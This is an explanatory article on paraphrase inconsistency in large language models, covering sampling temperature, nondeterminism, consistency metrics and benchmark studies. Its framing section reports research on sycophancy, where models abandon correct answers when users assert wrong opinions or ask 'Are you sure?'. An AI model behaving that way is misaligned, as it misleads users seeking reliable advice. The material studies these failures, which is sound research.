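# Inconsistency of large language models under paraphrased questions, and why it matters for advice

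## What it means to ask the same question and get a different answer

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, do sums and get advice about their health, money and obligations to others. The answer sometimes depends on how the question is worded, so if two people ask the same thing in different words, one may get a yes and the other a no.

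An early example comes from Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). On 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researchers asked it several versions of an old philosophical dilemma. One read "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" Another was about the right thing to do if the speaker "had to choose between letting five people die or sacrificing another person". They started a new conversation before each question so that nothing said earlier could affect the answer. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it.

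*The moral authority of ChatGPT*, a 2023 preprint by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, reports that the chatbot took sides "randomly" as the researchers rephrased the question and kept asking it. Rephrasing a question and repeating it are different tests, and either could have produced the contradictory answers. Newer models answer the classic form of the dilemma, in which a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, without visible wavering. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 all judged pulling the lever permissible with a confidence of five out of five, but this result covers only one wording.

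### From wording to answer

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time rather than looking it up. The software splits the incoming text into tokens, and the model uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again until the answer is complete. "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and "Does cooked rice freeze well enough to keep?" are different sequences of tokens, so the procedure doesn't guarantee the same probabilities for both.

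Each word a model chooses also constrains the next. An answer that happens to start with "Yes" tends to continue with reasons for yes. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophical paper, concludes from this that a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions, even when the context is the same.

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks the next token. At temperature 1, it draws the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Lower temperatures shift the odds towards the more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one. A token with probability p gets the weight p^(1/T), where T is the temperature, and the software rescales the weights to add up to 1.

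An invented example shows why temperature matters when comparing wordings. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single word, and under one wording gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45. At temperature 1, two people who type the same question will get opposite answers about half the time. At 0.5, "no" still turns up in 40% of answers, and at 0 it never does. Now suppose a rewording shifts the probabilities to 0.48 and 0.52. At temperature 0, the rewording always changes the answer from "yes" to "no". At temperature 1, the two wordings produce opposite answers about half the time, hardly more often than two answers to the same wording differ. Someone who compared only one answer to each wording and found that they differed would therefore be wrong to blame the wording.

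So the near-tie remains at temperature 0, but someone would notice it only by rewording the question, not by repeating it. *GYROval* (2026) quotes Miller's statistical version of this point, a warning that lowering the temperature may simply move the variation from repeats of one question to the differences between questions.

Users often cannot choose the temperature. Anthropic's developer documentation gives a default of 1.0 for its Claude models, and GPT-5 does not let users set it, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

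Even at temperature 0, identical questions can get different answers. The explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits. With three digits, for example, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250. The total of a long sum therefore depends slightly on the order of the additions, which is affected by how many users' requests the server processes together in a batch. Other people's traffic can thus slightly change the probabilities a model computes, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one is chosen. The lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open-weight model and got 80 different completions, as *GYROval* reports; after the lab removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

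*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, at temperatures above 0, such numerical variation mattered for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and had a negligible effect on those with probabilities near 0 or 1. An answer that the model produces with near-certainty will therefore usually stay the same when the question is repeated.

### Paraphrase and contradiction

Here, a paraphrase is a rewording that asks for the same information under the same assumptions, so that the same answer is correct. Researchers who generate paraphrases by machine have had to state such requirements explicitly. The instructions in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) require "same truth conditions, no new sub-questions". Those in *Hallucination-R1* (2026) allow changes to word order, grammar and style, but forbid adding conditions or changing the people, times, places or numbers in the question. Faghih,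 Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ask for the same intent, assumptions and required information, and call a failure to keep them "meaning drift".

Two answers contradict each other when a person could not accept both, or could not act on both. "Soak the beans overnight" and "give the beans eight hours in water" differ in nearly every word but give the same advice. Faghih and colleagues count 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer in their mathematical tests.

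Paraphrase inconsistency, as the term is used here, means incompatible answers from one model to paraphrases of one question. Counting differing texts measures something else, since a model can produce a hundred different texts that all mean "no", and it gives much larger numbers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats of a prompt with slightly altered versions at temperature 0. The share of distinct outputs rose from about 0.24 under repeats to 0.57 after alterations for gpt-4o-mini, and from 0.09 to 0.27 for the smaller llama3.1-8b, so small changes to the prompt do affect the output. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

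### Five ways of asking again

Someone deciding whether to eat leftovers might ask a language model, "Can I eat cooked rice that sat on the kitchen counter overnight?"

A user might open a new chat and type exactly the same words. If one answer is yes and the other no, at least one is wrong, and the wording can't explain this fault because it didn't change. The rate at which this happens is the model's repeat disagreement. For a request with many good answers, such as a name for a cat, variety is harmless and may be what the user wants. Moral advice is less clear-cut, since a question may have no settled answer. Krügel and colleagues nevertheless hold that a reliable adviser must give the same advice on the same issue, and a verdict seems of little use if asking again reverses it.

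Someone might instead ask, "Is cooked rice still okay to eat after a night on the kitchen counter?" This is a strict paraphrase, which by definition has the same correct answer as the original question, so a contradictory answer is always a fault. The change in wording caused the contradiction only if answers conflict more often across the two wordings than when either one is repeated.

A third version is "Cooked rice that sat on the kitchen counter overnight is fine to eat, isn't it?" This is an example of framing, which is wording that leans towards an answer or stresses one side. A reply may reasonably address the user's assumption and correct it at more length, but the verdict should stay the same. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) distinguish revising an answer in response to new evidence or a good argument, which is rational, from revising it because the user sounds certain, which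 is a response to social pressure. The tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want is called sycophancy.

A few words can change how a question is framed. In *SyPS* (2026), one template describes a situation neutrally, another opens with the user saying they are "completely sure", and in a third the user pleads for reassurance. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 21 ways of adding a user's opinion to factual questions on 14 models. The framing with "we" had the strongest effect. When the prompt gave a wrong opinion in the form "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", accuracy fell to 28%, 29 points lower than for the question alone. Each question had one checkable answer, so the changed answers were plainly worse. Seo and colleagues also point out that a user's correct suggestion can lead a model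 to correct a wrong answer. The user is then better off, though the model has still changed its answer because of the user's opinion.

A user can also add a new fact to the rice question: "Can I eat cooked rice that sat overnight on an unheated porch at 2 °C?" That is about as cold as a refrigerator, so the answer should change, and a model that still gave a flat no would be failing to account for the temperature. Most real follow-up questions probably add facts in this way, which is one reason why a user who gets two different answers in daily life has not necessarily found an inconsistency.

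Lastly, the user may reply to the answer with "Are you sure?" The input now includes the first answer, but the reply gives no reason to think that answer was wrong. The model should correct a mistake if it finds one on a second look, but it shouldn't abandon a correct answer. Seo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Laban and others in which asking "Are you sure?" was enough to make models reverse correct answers. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) continues the pressure over several rounds, some of which include a rationale, and records accuracy and changes of answer after each round. A change is harder to judge when the user gives a rationale, because a good argument is new information that can justify a different answer, while a bad one shouldn't be enough.

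### The reversed question

A model can also contradict itself on questions that are not paraphrases. "Which of these answers are correct?" and "Which of these answers are incorrect?" call for opposite lists, so a model is inconsistent if it puts the same answer on both lists or leaves it off both. Ahn and Yin named this failure in the title of their 2025 paper, *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*.

In one example, the problem is to find the greatest whole number n for which 101 × n² is no more than 10,000, with 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 as the options. When asked for the correct answers, GPT-4 gave 9, which is right, but when asked for the incorrect ones, it gave 9, 10 and 11. It therefore listed 9 as both correct and incorrect, and implied that 7 and 8 were correct by leaving them off the second list.

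Ahn and Yin score this by comparing the answers the model picked as correct with those left after removing its "incorrect" picks. They measure the overlap with F1, a standard statistic that runs from 0 to 1, and subtract the result from 1. The example scores 1, the worst possible. Across three sets of mathematical and scientific problems, GPT-4 averaged 0.40 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B averaged 0.80. These averages are not the share of questions each model answered inconsistently. The weaker models' scores also overstate their inconsistency, because these models often returned nothing usable and the measure penalises a pair of blank answers as well as a real contradiction.

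Chance and phrasing explain little of the inconsistency. On the school mathematics problems, two rewordings of the instructions changed GPT-4's inconsistency score by less than 0.02, and the score varied even less across five repeats. Ahn and Yin suspect that the models have trouble with negation. Models with higher inconsistency scores also made more errors on a separate test of negated sentences, with a correlation of 0.67, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only six models. A user could run into the problem by asking which of five medicines are safe to combine, asking on another day which are not, and getting answers that conflict.

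### Equivalence is a matter of degree

Everything above assumes that one can tell when two questions are the same. Often one can, but a rewording may keep the literal request and change its presuppositions, its tone, or what it suggests about the speaker. "How much wine is safe during pregnancy?" presupposes that some amount is safe, unlike "Is any wine safe during pregnancy?" "Is it worth repairing my car?" differs in tone from "Is it worth throwing more money at my car?" A question about "my kid's tummy ache" suggests a parent, while the same question about "paediatric abdominal pain" suggests a nurse or a doctor. The answers to those two speakers could reasonably differ in detail, but if the symptoms are urgent, both answers should include that.

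Some wordings both frame a question and add information. One claim that Seo and colleagues tested is that an expert in the area said the answer was X. Among people, an expert's word is evidence, and a listener who gave it no weight would be making a mistake. But a model cannot check that the expert exists, so it is unclear how much the claim should change its answer. Counting every change as sycophancy in a test means assuming that the claim should have no effect.

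Researchers set explicit criteria for when two wordings count as the same question. Faghih and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if a second program judged that each question implied the other, with a score of at least 0.75, and a model judge (a language model that decides whether two texts mean the same) agreed. When they had people check about 1,250 of the pairs, agreement that both questions asked exactly the same thing ranged from 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset, which leaves a few pairs in every hundred open to dispute. *Hallucination-R1* keeps the facts fixed but deliberately asks for double negatives, nested clauses and archaic phrasing. Such questions may pass every test of equivalence and still be questions hardly anybody would type, so a model's failures on them are weaker evidence about ordinary use.

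By these standards the two questions from December 2022 are not strict paraphrases. "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" specifies no situation, so it covers a surgeon who kills a healthy patient for his organs as well as a runaway trolley. In the other version, the speaker has to choose between "letting die" and "sacrificing". Somebody could answer no to the first and yes to the second without contradiction. Krügel and colleagues call them "essentially the same question", which is fair in everyday speech, and most people asking either would want the same advice. Since the researchers published no count of the answers each wording received when repeated, the opposite answers could have come from chance, the wording, or a difference in meaning.

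## How inconsistency is measured

A test that can separate the possible causes of the two trolley answers needs several wordings with the same meaning, more than one answer to each wording, and a rule for deciding which answers agree. Researchers make these choices differently, so their figures for the same model can differ widely.

### Making the rewordings

For *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues took questions from four benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain math problems. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrote each question several times. To make the rewrites more varied, each request included a hint about structure (reorder the clauses, switch between active and passive) or tone (formal, casual, inquisitive).

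A program then discarded near-copies. It counted the words that a rewording shared with the original, divided that count by the number of words in the shorter of the two, and kept the rewording only if the result was below 0.8. If the original were "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?", the program would discard "How long does cooked rice keep in a fridge?", which shares eight of its nine words (0.89). It would keep "For how many days can I refrigerate cooked rice?", which shares three of nine (0.33).

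The remaining rewordings then went through the two meaning checks already described, one by a model judge (again GPT-4.1-mini) and one by a program that tests whether each question implies the other. A one-way test would pass a rewording that leaves something out.

The people who checked the pairs agreed with these decisions least often on the math problems, at 94.6% for MATH-500 and 92.4% for GSM8K.

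These percentages apply to single pairs, but a GSM8K question had 8.4 rewordings on average, and one faulty rewording is enough to produce a spurious conflict. If the disputed 7.6% were all faulty and spread evenly, about half of the questions would contain at least one faulty rewording (1 − 0.924^8.4 ≈ 0.49). Faghih and colleagues therefore repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter filter that also required GPT-5 to accept each rewording, which raised human agreement to about 97.7%. The general pattern held. But the share of questions on which the original answer differed from the majority answer fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-Mini, while it barely changed for the weakest models. Some of the little inconsistency found in the stronger models therefore probably came from faulty rewordings.

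A single bad template can distort the measurement more. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests whether model judges change their verdicts when the grading instructions change. In an earlier version of the test, one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, which raised every judge's measured disagreement. The researchers withdrew that version, which also had other faults. The new version uses only 20 instructions, which form 40 pairs, so a reader can check all of them by eye, but no one independent did so before the release.

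### Deciding which answers agree

Single-word answers are the easiest to compare. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested older language models that fill in a blank, using pairs such as "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". If a model fills in two different television networks, the answers contradict each other. But different words can both be correct. A person can be born in both a city and the country around it, and Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria. The paper's consistency score excludes relations with several right answers, such as shared borders.

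Chatbots answer in sentences, which makes comparing words less reliable. In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023), Raj, Gupta and colleagues therefore replaced the test for identical words. They used models to check whether two answers have the same meaning, one follows from the other, or they contradict each other. Three volunteers labelled pairs of answers to 100 questions, and scores based on meaning matched their labels better than scores based on shared words.

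Faghih and colleagues used a different method for factual questions. Their graders compare each answer with the known correct one and mark it correct, incorrect or not attempted, and two answers count as agreeing if they get the same mark. This makes grading easier but misses some contradictions. If a treaty dates from 1918 and a model gives 1912 under one wording and 1915 under another, both answers are marked incorrect and so count as agreeing. The method also counts "I don't know" and a wrong date as a conflict, although the two replies are not really incompatible. The measured rate of contradiction can therefore be higher or lower than the true rate. For the mathematical problems, the researchers also calculated scores counting each different wrong number as a separate answer.

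### The measures in a worked example

Suppose a model answers four questions in five wordings each, the original and four rewordings, and every answer is simply right or wrong.

| Question | Answer to the original wording | Right answers out of 5 | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 5 | right |
| 2 | right | 3 | right |
| 3 | right | 1 | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | 3 | right |

Let c be the number of right answers to a question and n the number of wordings, here 5. The main measures are as follows.

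| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | share of questions right in the original wording | 3/4 = 75% |
| Majority accuracy | share of questions with a right majority answer | 3/4 = 75% |
| Average accuracy | mean of c/n | 12/20 = 60% |
| Mismatch rate | share of questions where original and majority answers differ | 2/4 = 50% |
| Flip rate | share of rewordings whose answer differs from the original's | 9/16 = 56% |
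| Conflicting answers | share of questions with 0 < c < n | 3/4 = 75% |
| Any-wording accuracy | share of questions with c ≥ 1 | 4/4 = 100% |
| Every-wording accuracy | share of questions with c = n | 1/4 = 25% |

The model's original answer to question 3 was right but its majority answer was wrong, and the reverse was true for question 4. These changes cancel out, leaving both original and majority accuracy at 75%, so comparing only those two figures would wrongly suggest that rewording made no difference.

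"Flip rate" can refer to several calculations. The one in the table compares each rewording with the original. Faghih and colleagues instead take the questions a model got right in the original wording and calculate how often the majority answer is wrong, which is one in three here. For the questions it got wrong, they calculate how often the majority answer is right. Here there is only one such question, and its majority answer is right, so the rate is 100%. Flip rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same calculation.

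Any-wording accuracy is meant to estimate what a model knows but does not always produce. Faghih and colleagues argue that a model is very unlikely to guess the right answer when it can write anything. This is reasonable for questions about names and dates, but much less so when there are few possible answers. Random guessing on five wordings of a yes-or-no question would get at least one right 97% of the time. With four options, it would do so 76% of the time.

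Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of wordings that get the same answer, so measuring it does not require a known correct answer. The consistency score of Elazar and colleagues is calculated this way. A set of n wordings makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five wordings make ten. In question 2, three wordings get the right answer and two get the same wrong answer. Three pairs therefore match on the right answer and one on the wrong answer, for an agreement of 4/10. The four questions score 1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, an average of 0.6.

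High agreement can also come from a model that nearly always gives the same reply. If a model says "yes" to 90% of questions, its answers to two unrelated questions will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. For this model, an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

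Normalised entropy describes how spread out the answers are. The entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each category and Σ means adding up over the categories. Dividing it by a maximum puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, but researchers use different maximums. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, use the logarithm of the number of possible verdicts, while Faghih and colleagues use the logarithm of the number of paraphrases. For question 2, the same three right and two wrong answers give 0.97, almost the maximum, if the entropy is divided by log 2, but 0.49 if it is divided by log 4 for the four rewordings.

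### Separating the wording from chance

None of these measures separates the effect of the wording from repeat disagreement, but a short calculation shows how to do so.

Suppose a model says "yes" with probability p under one wording and q under another, and each answer is an independent draw. Two answers to different wordings disagree if one is yes and the other no, which has the probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

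Two answers to the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for one wording and 2q(1 − q) for the other. The average of the two is

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q².

If a model answers yes with probability p to one wording and q to another, subtracting the average disagreement within wordings from the disagreement between them leaves p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)². This is zero when p and q are equal and grows with the difference between them. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, answers to different wordings disagree 58% of the time, and answers to the same wording disagree 42% of the time. The rewording accounts for the remaining 16 percentage points.

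Raw disagreement between answers to paraphrased questions can give the wrong impression of which models are sensitive to wording, because a model may also give different answers when the same prompt is repeated. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to equivalent prompts with answers to exact repeats. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, gave different answers on 42.7% of the equivalent prompts, and GPT-4.1 did so on 12.1%. On exact repeats, the rates were 35.2% and 3.6%. Subtracting the repeat rates leaves 7.5 points of disagreement due to rewording for Qwen3.5-9B and 8.5 for GPT-4.1.

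That comparison repeated only the original prompt, and *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* notes that resampling both versions would be better. The formula shows why. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, answers to the two wordings disagree half the time. Answers to the first wording also disagree with each other half the time, so repeating only that wording would suggest no effect. Answers to the second disagree with each other 18% of the time, so repeating only that one would suggest an effect of 32 percentage points. Averaging the two estimates gives the correct effect, 16 points.

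Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, ran the full comparison at temperature 0.7, with seven wordings per question and five answers to each. Different wordings produced more disagreement about correctness than repeats of the same wording did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, disagreement was 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between repeats. By the formula above, this difference of 10.6 points corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.33 (the square root of 0.106) between the chances of a right answer under two wordings. The gap probably varies by question, and an average like this could come from large gaps on a few questions and none on the rest.

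Repeats are still needed at temperature 0. In the same study, exact repeats at that setting differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases. Even small rates like these can affect many questions when each question has many wordings. Faghih and colleagues ran Qwen-3 8B twice on the same GSM8K wordings at temperature 0. Only 2.2% of the paraphrases changed between right and wrong, but 11.6% of the questions had a different number of right answers. The share of questions with conflicting answers is especially sensitive to such changes, since one stray answer among seven is enough for a question to count as conflicting.

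Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found 4 to 13% disagreement between repeated moral verdicts on the same text. To make the baseline more reliable, they ask for a verdict on the unchanged text three times and count a flip only when the verdict on a changed version differs from the most common of the three.

Subtraction can make rewording seem to have little effect on a model whose answers to the same question already vary a lot. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 model judges two wordings of each grading instruction and repeated both. When rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, the small model Llama3-8B always gave the same rating when the wording was repeated exactly, but only 67% of the time when it changed. One version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same rating 63% of the time in both cases. Subtraction gives an effect of 33 percentage points for Llama and almost none for DeepSeek, even though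 DeepSeek was slightly more likely to give a different rating when the instruction was reworded.

When a judge agrees with itself on less than 90% of repeats, the researchers don't interpret the difference between its disagreement across paraphrases and its disagreement across repeats. This keeps noisy judges from looking robust, but it also leaves out the judges whose answers vary most. A study should report both total disagreement and the difference. Total disagreement matters to someone who asks once and acts on the answer, whatever the cause, while the difference helps identify the cause and whether more careful wording would help.

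Repeating a question does not show whether a model's answer would change if the question were reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose and ranked 20 genes from the same table of data under two similar prompts. Some models gave very similar lists each time they received the same prompt, but substantially different lists for the two prompts.

### The number of wordings

A question counts towards every-wording accuracy only if the model answers it correctly under every wording tested, so testing more wordings tends to lower the score. If a model gets a question right under 90% of possible wordings, its chance of getting it right under all the wordings tested is 59% with five randomly chosen wordings and 35% with ten. Questions with conflicting answers also become more common, because an extra wording can introduce a conflict but can't remove one.

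The four questions from the example show how much this matters. If a researcher had used only some of the five wordings, chosen at random, the expected results would have been as follows.

| Wordings per question | Any-wording accuracy | Every-wording accuracy | Conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 4 | 95% | 25% | 70% |
| 5 | 100% | 25% | 75% |

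Two studies of the same model and the same questions could thus report conflicts on 40% and 75% of questions if they used different numbers of wordings. Expected average accuracy and expected pairwise agreement would both be 60% for any number of wordings from two upwards.

Faghih and colleagues propose comparing studies that used different numbers of wordings by calculating scores for the same number, k, after the answers are collected. If a model got c of a question's m wordings right, the chance that k wordings chosen at random from the m are all right is the number of ways to choose k from c, divided by the number of ways to choose k from m. For question 2, with three right answers out of five and k = 2, there are three ways to choose two right answers and ten ways to choose any two, so the chance is 0.3. The chance that at least one is right is 1 minus the same fraction calculated for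 the wrong answers, or 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Averaging these chances over the questions gives the 40% and 80% in the table's second row. Faghih and colleagues report their results for k = 5 as Reliable@5 and Access@5.

Faghih and colleagues describe the share of questions with mixed results as a lower bound, because people can phrase a question in far more ways than any test includes. This holds only to the extent that the paraphrases are sound and the model's answers are stable when the same wording is repeated, since faulty paraphrases and chance both raise the measured share.

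### Is the grading to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work comes from crude scoring. A model may give the same answer in different words under two prompts, and a rigid scoring program then accepts one and rejects the other. One common method scores an answer by its word overlap with the expected answer, so "fifty years" gets only half credit if the expected answer is "50 years".

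Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. They graded the answers both by the usual automatic rules and with a model judge that compared them with the correct answers. The two methods differed most on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Under the usual method, which scores the probabilities a model assigns to the options instead of its written reply, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also varied less between templates with the model judge, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

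Grading with a good set of rules also gives stable rankings. On the MATH benchmark, where the program recognises equivalent expressions, rankings were as stable as with the judge (0.96 in both cases). Two older models also became much steadier when a judge graded them, so improvements in newer models are not the whole explanation.

To check the judge, three students graded 600 answers from each benchmark, making 10,800 judgements in total. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's overall (kappa of 0.92), but less closely on questions about stories (0.67).

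This is strong evidence against studies that infer inconsistency from large swings in accuracy under rigid scoring, but much weaker evidence that models answer each question consistently. Even with the students' grades, only 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues present this as high agreement, but it means 27% of questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the figure was 48%. Accuracy can stay level while this happens, as in the worked example, because gains and losses cancel out. Some of those changes may have been run-to-run variation, since the study did not subtract repeat disagreement.

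The templates also kept the wording of each question the same, changing only the instructions around it, the labels of the options or the requested form of the reply. For SimpleQA, most of them just added a sentence such as "Use evidence and reasoning to construct your answer" before the question. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a person rewords the question itself.

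Tests that reword the question and grade free-text answers by meaning still find inconsistency. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, four models graded each factual answer, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI models. Different wordings of the same question still led to conflicting grades on up to 47% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Grading error is an even less likely explanation for the results in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, which compares different wordings with exact repeats and uses the same kind of grading for both. Random grading errors would raise the measured inconsistency for both, not just for the rewordings.

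The graders may still have influenced the results. *Same Question, Different Answers* includes 511 TruthfulQA questions, but its published scores cover between 226 and 419 of them, depending on the model, presumably because the graders could not agree on the rest. It is unclear whether the missing questions would have shown more or less inconsistency.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply to Hua's argument by pointing out that wording also affects model judges. Among judges that gave the same verdict on at least 90% of repeats, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by about 6 points for deciding whether a statement was true and by 18 points for rating summaries. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent grading prompts led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, a small sample. Keeping the grading prompt fixed avoids this problem, but the judge could still be affected by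 how the answers are phrased.

Grading is most reliable when there is a short correct answer to compare with. Advice seldom has one, and even people find it hard to classify. In a study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, two annotators sorted 100 free-form replies about personal conflicts into five categories of blame and agreed on only 66%. When they had to decide only whether the person asking was at fault, they agreed on 89%. If a study sorts advice into fine categories, uncertainty about how to classify a reply can therefore look like a change in what the model recommends.

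## Factual and mathematical questions

Factual and mathematical questions have short correct answers, so the effect of wording is easiest to see in them. ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, covers 38 kinds of fact. The most consistent model they tested, a version of Google's BERT, gave the same answer for only about 60% of pairs of sentences with the same meaning.

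BERT could do little more than fill in blanks and had not been trained to answer questions. Newer models do better. Faghih and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received the same mark on two randomly chosen wordings of a question about 86% of the time for the short factual questions in SimpleQA, and 92% of the time for the school maths problems in GSM8K. These figures are only loosely comparable with BERT's, because ParaRel counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, while this marking gives both the same mark.

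### Steady averages, changing answers

*Same Question, Different Answers*, which Faghih and colleagues published in July 2026, covers 13 models: four from OpenAI, seven from Alibaba's Qwen series and two from Meta's Llama series. The researchers ran each model at temperature 0 on samples of 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500.

Rewording affected verdicts on individual questions more than it affected average accuracy. Average accuracy over all wordings was within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording in most cases, and the largest drop was 7.3 points. But the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict on up to 23% of questions (the mismatch rate), and up to 47% of questions had conflicting verdicts among their wordings. The table gives the mismatch rate for seven of the models.

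| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.8% | 16.5% | 12.7% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 16.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 6.9% | 11.1% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 9.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |

A low rate isn't always a good sign. Llama-3.1 8B has the lowest rate in the table because it declined to answer 96% of the SimpleQA questions. GPT-4.1-Mini looks more consistent on SimpleQA than the larger GPT-4.1, but it answered 80% of the original questions wrongly and seldom declined, so in most cases where it was consistent, it was wrong every time.

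Average accuracy can stay almost the same while the verdicts on individual questions change. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the questions right in the original wording and 38.4% by majority, but the verdict changed on 13.9% of the questions. The table converts the published rates into numbers of questions to show how the changes cancel out. The last column is for Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model whose accuracy on TruthfulQA did not change.

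| Change from original to majority verdict | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | GPT-4.1, GSM8K | Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions scored | 1,040 | 970 | 385 |
| Right answers lost | 45 | 17 | 22 |
| Right answers gained | 46 | 13 | 22 |
| Switches between wrong and declined | 54 | none | 45 |
| All changed verdicts | 145 | 30 | 89 |
| Net change in right answers | +1 | −4 | 0 |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 45 questions correctly in their original wording but not in most of the paraphrases, and for another 46 the reverse was true. The number of right answers therefore rose by only one, even though paraphrasing changed the result on 91 questions.

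Switches between a wrong answer and no answer make up much of the headline figures. Qwen-3 1.7B gave conflicting responses on 47% of the SimpleQA questions but got only about 1% right, so nearly all of those conflicts must be between guessing wrongly and declining to guess. Such a switch is not a contradiction, but it still matters to a user. Qwen-3 0.6B had an equally high rate on GSM8K, but those conflicts were between right and wrong answers, since the maths problems had no separate mark for declining.

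Several models also declined to answer more often when questions were reworded. GPT-4o declined 56% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording and 64% on average over all wordings, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 54% to 65%. Because of such shifts, 32% of the questions GPT-4o answered correctly in the original wording had no correct majority answer across wordings, compared with 42% for GPT-3.5 and 11% for GPT-4.1.

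### Why school maths looks so much steadier

GPT-4.1's verdict changed on only 3.1% of the GSM8K problems. The contrast with SimpleQA is partly because the model was right on 94% of GSM8K problems in the original wording and almost as many by majority answer, which left little room for changes in either direction. Its answers were still unstable on the few problems it found hard. Of the 58 problems it got wrong in the original wording, the majority answer was right on 22%, compared with 7% on SimpleQA.

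The results for other models fit this pattern. Faghih and colleagues compared accuracy on the original wording with accuracy when a correct answer to any wording counts. The gap was widest in models of middling strength, reaching about 30 points in some cases. Rewording rarely helps very weak models, which fail on any version, or very strong ones, which already get most questions right. Inconsistency seems to be concentrated in questions that a model can only just answer, and these questions differ between models.

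GPT-4.1's answers to school maths may show hardly any true paraphrase inconsistency. The 3.1% is within the range of disagreement that the same group found between exact repeats at temperature 0, and it fell further under the stricter check of the rewordings. The SimpleQA result is much more reliable, because it is several times larger and human checkers agreed that 97% of the rewordings they saw kept the original meaning.

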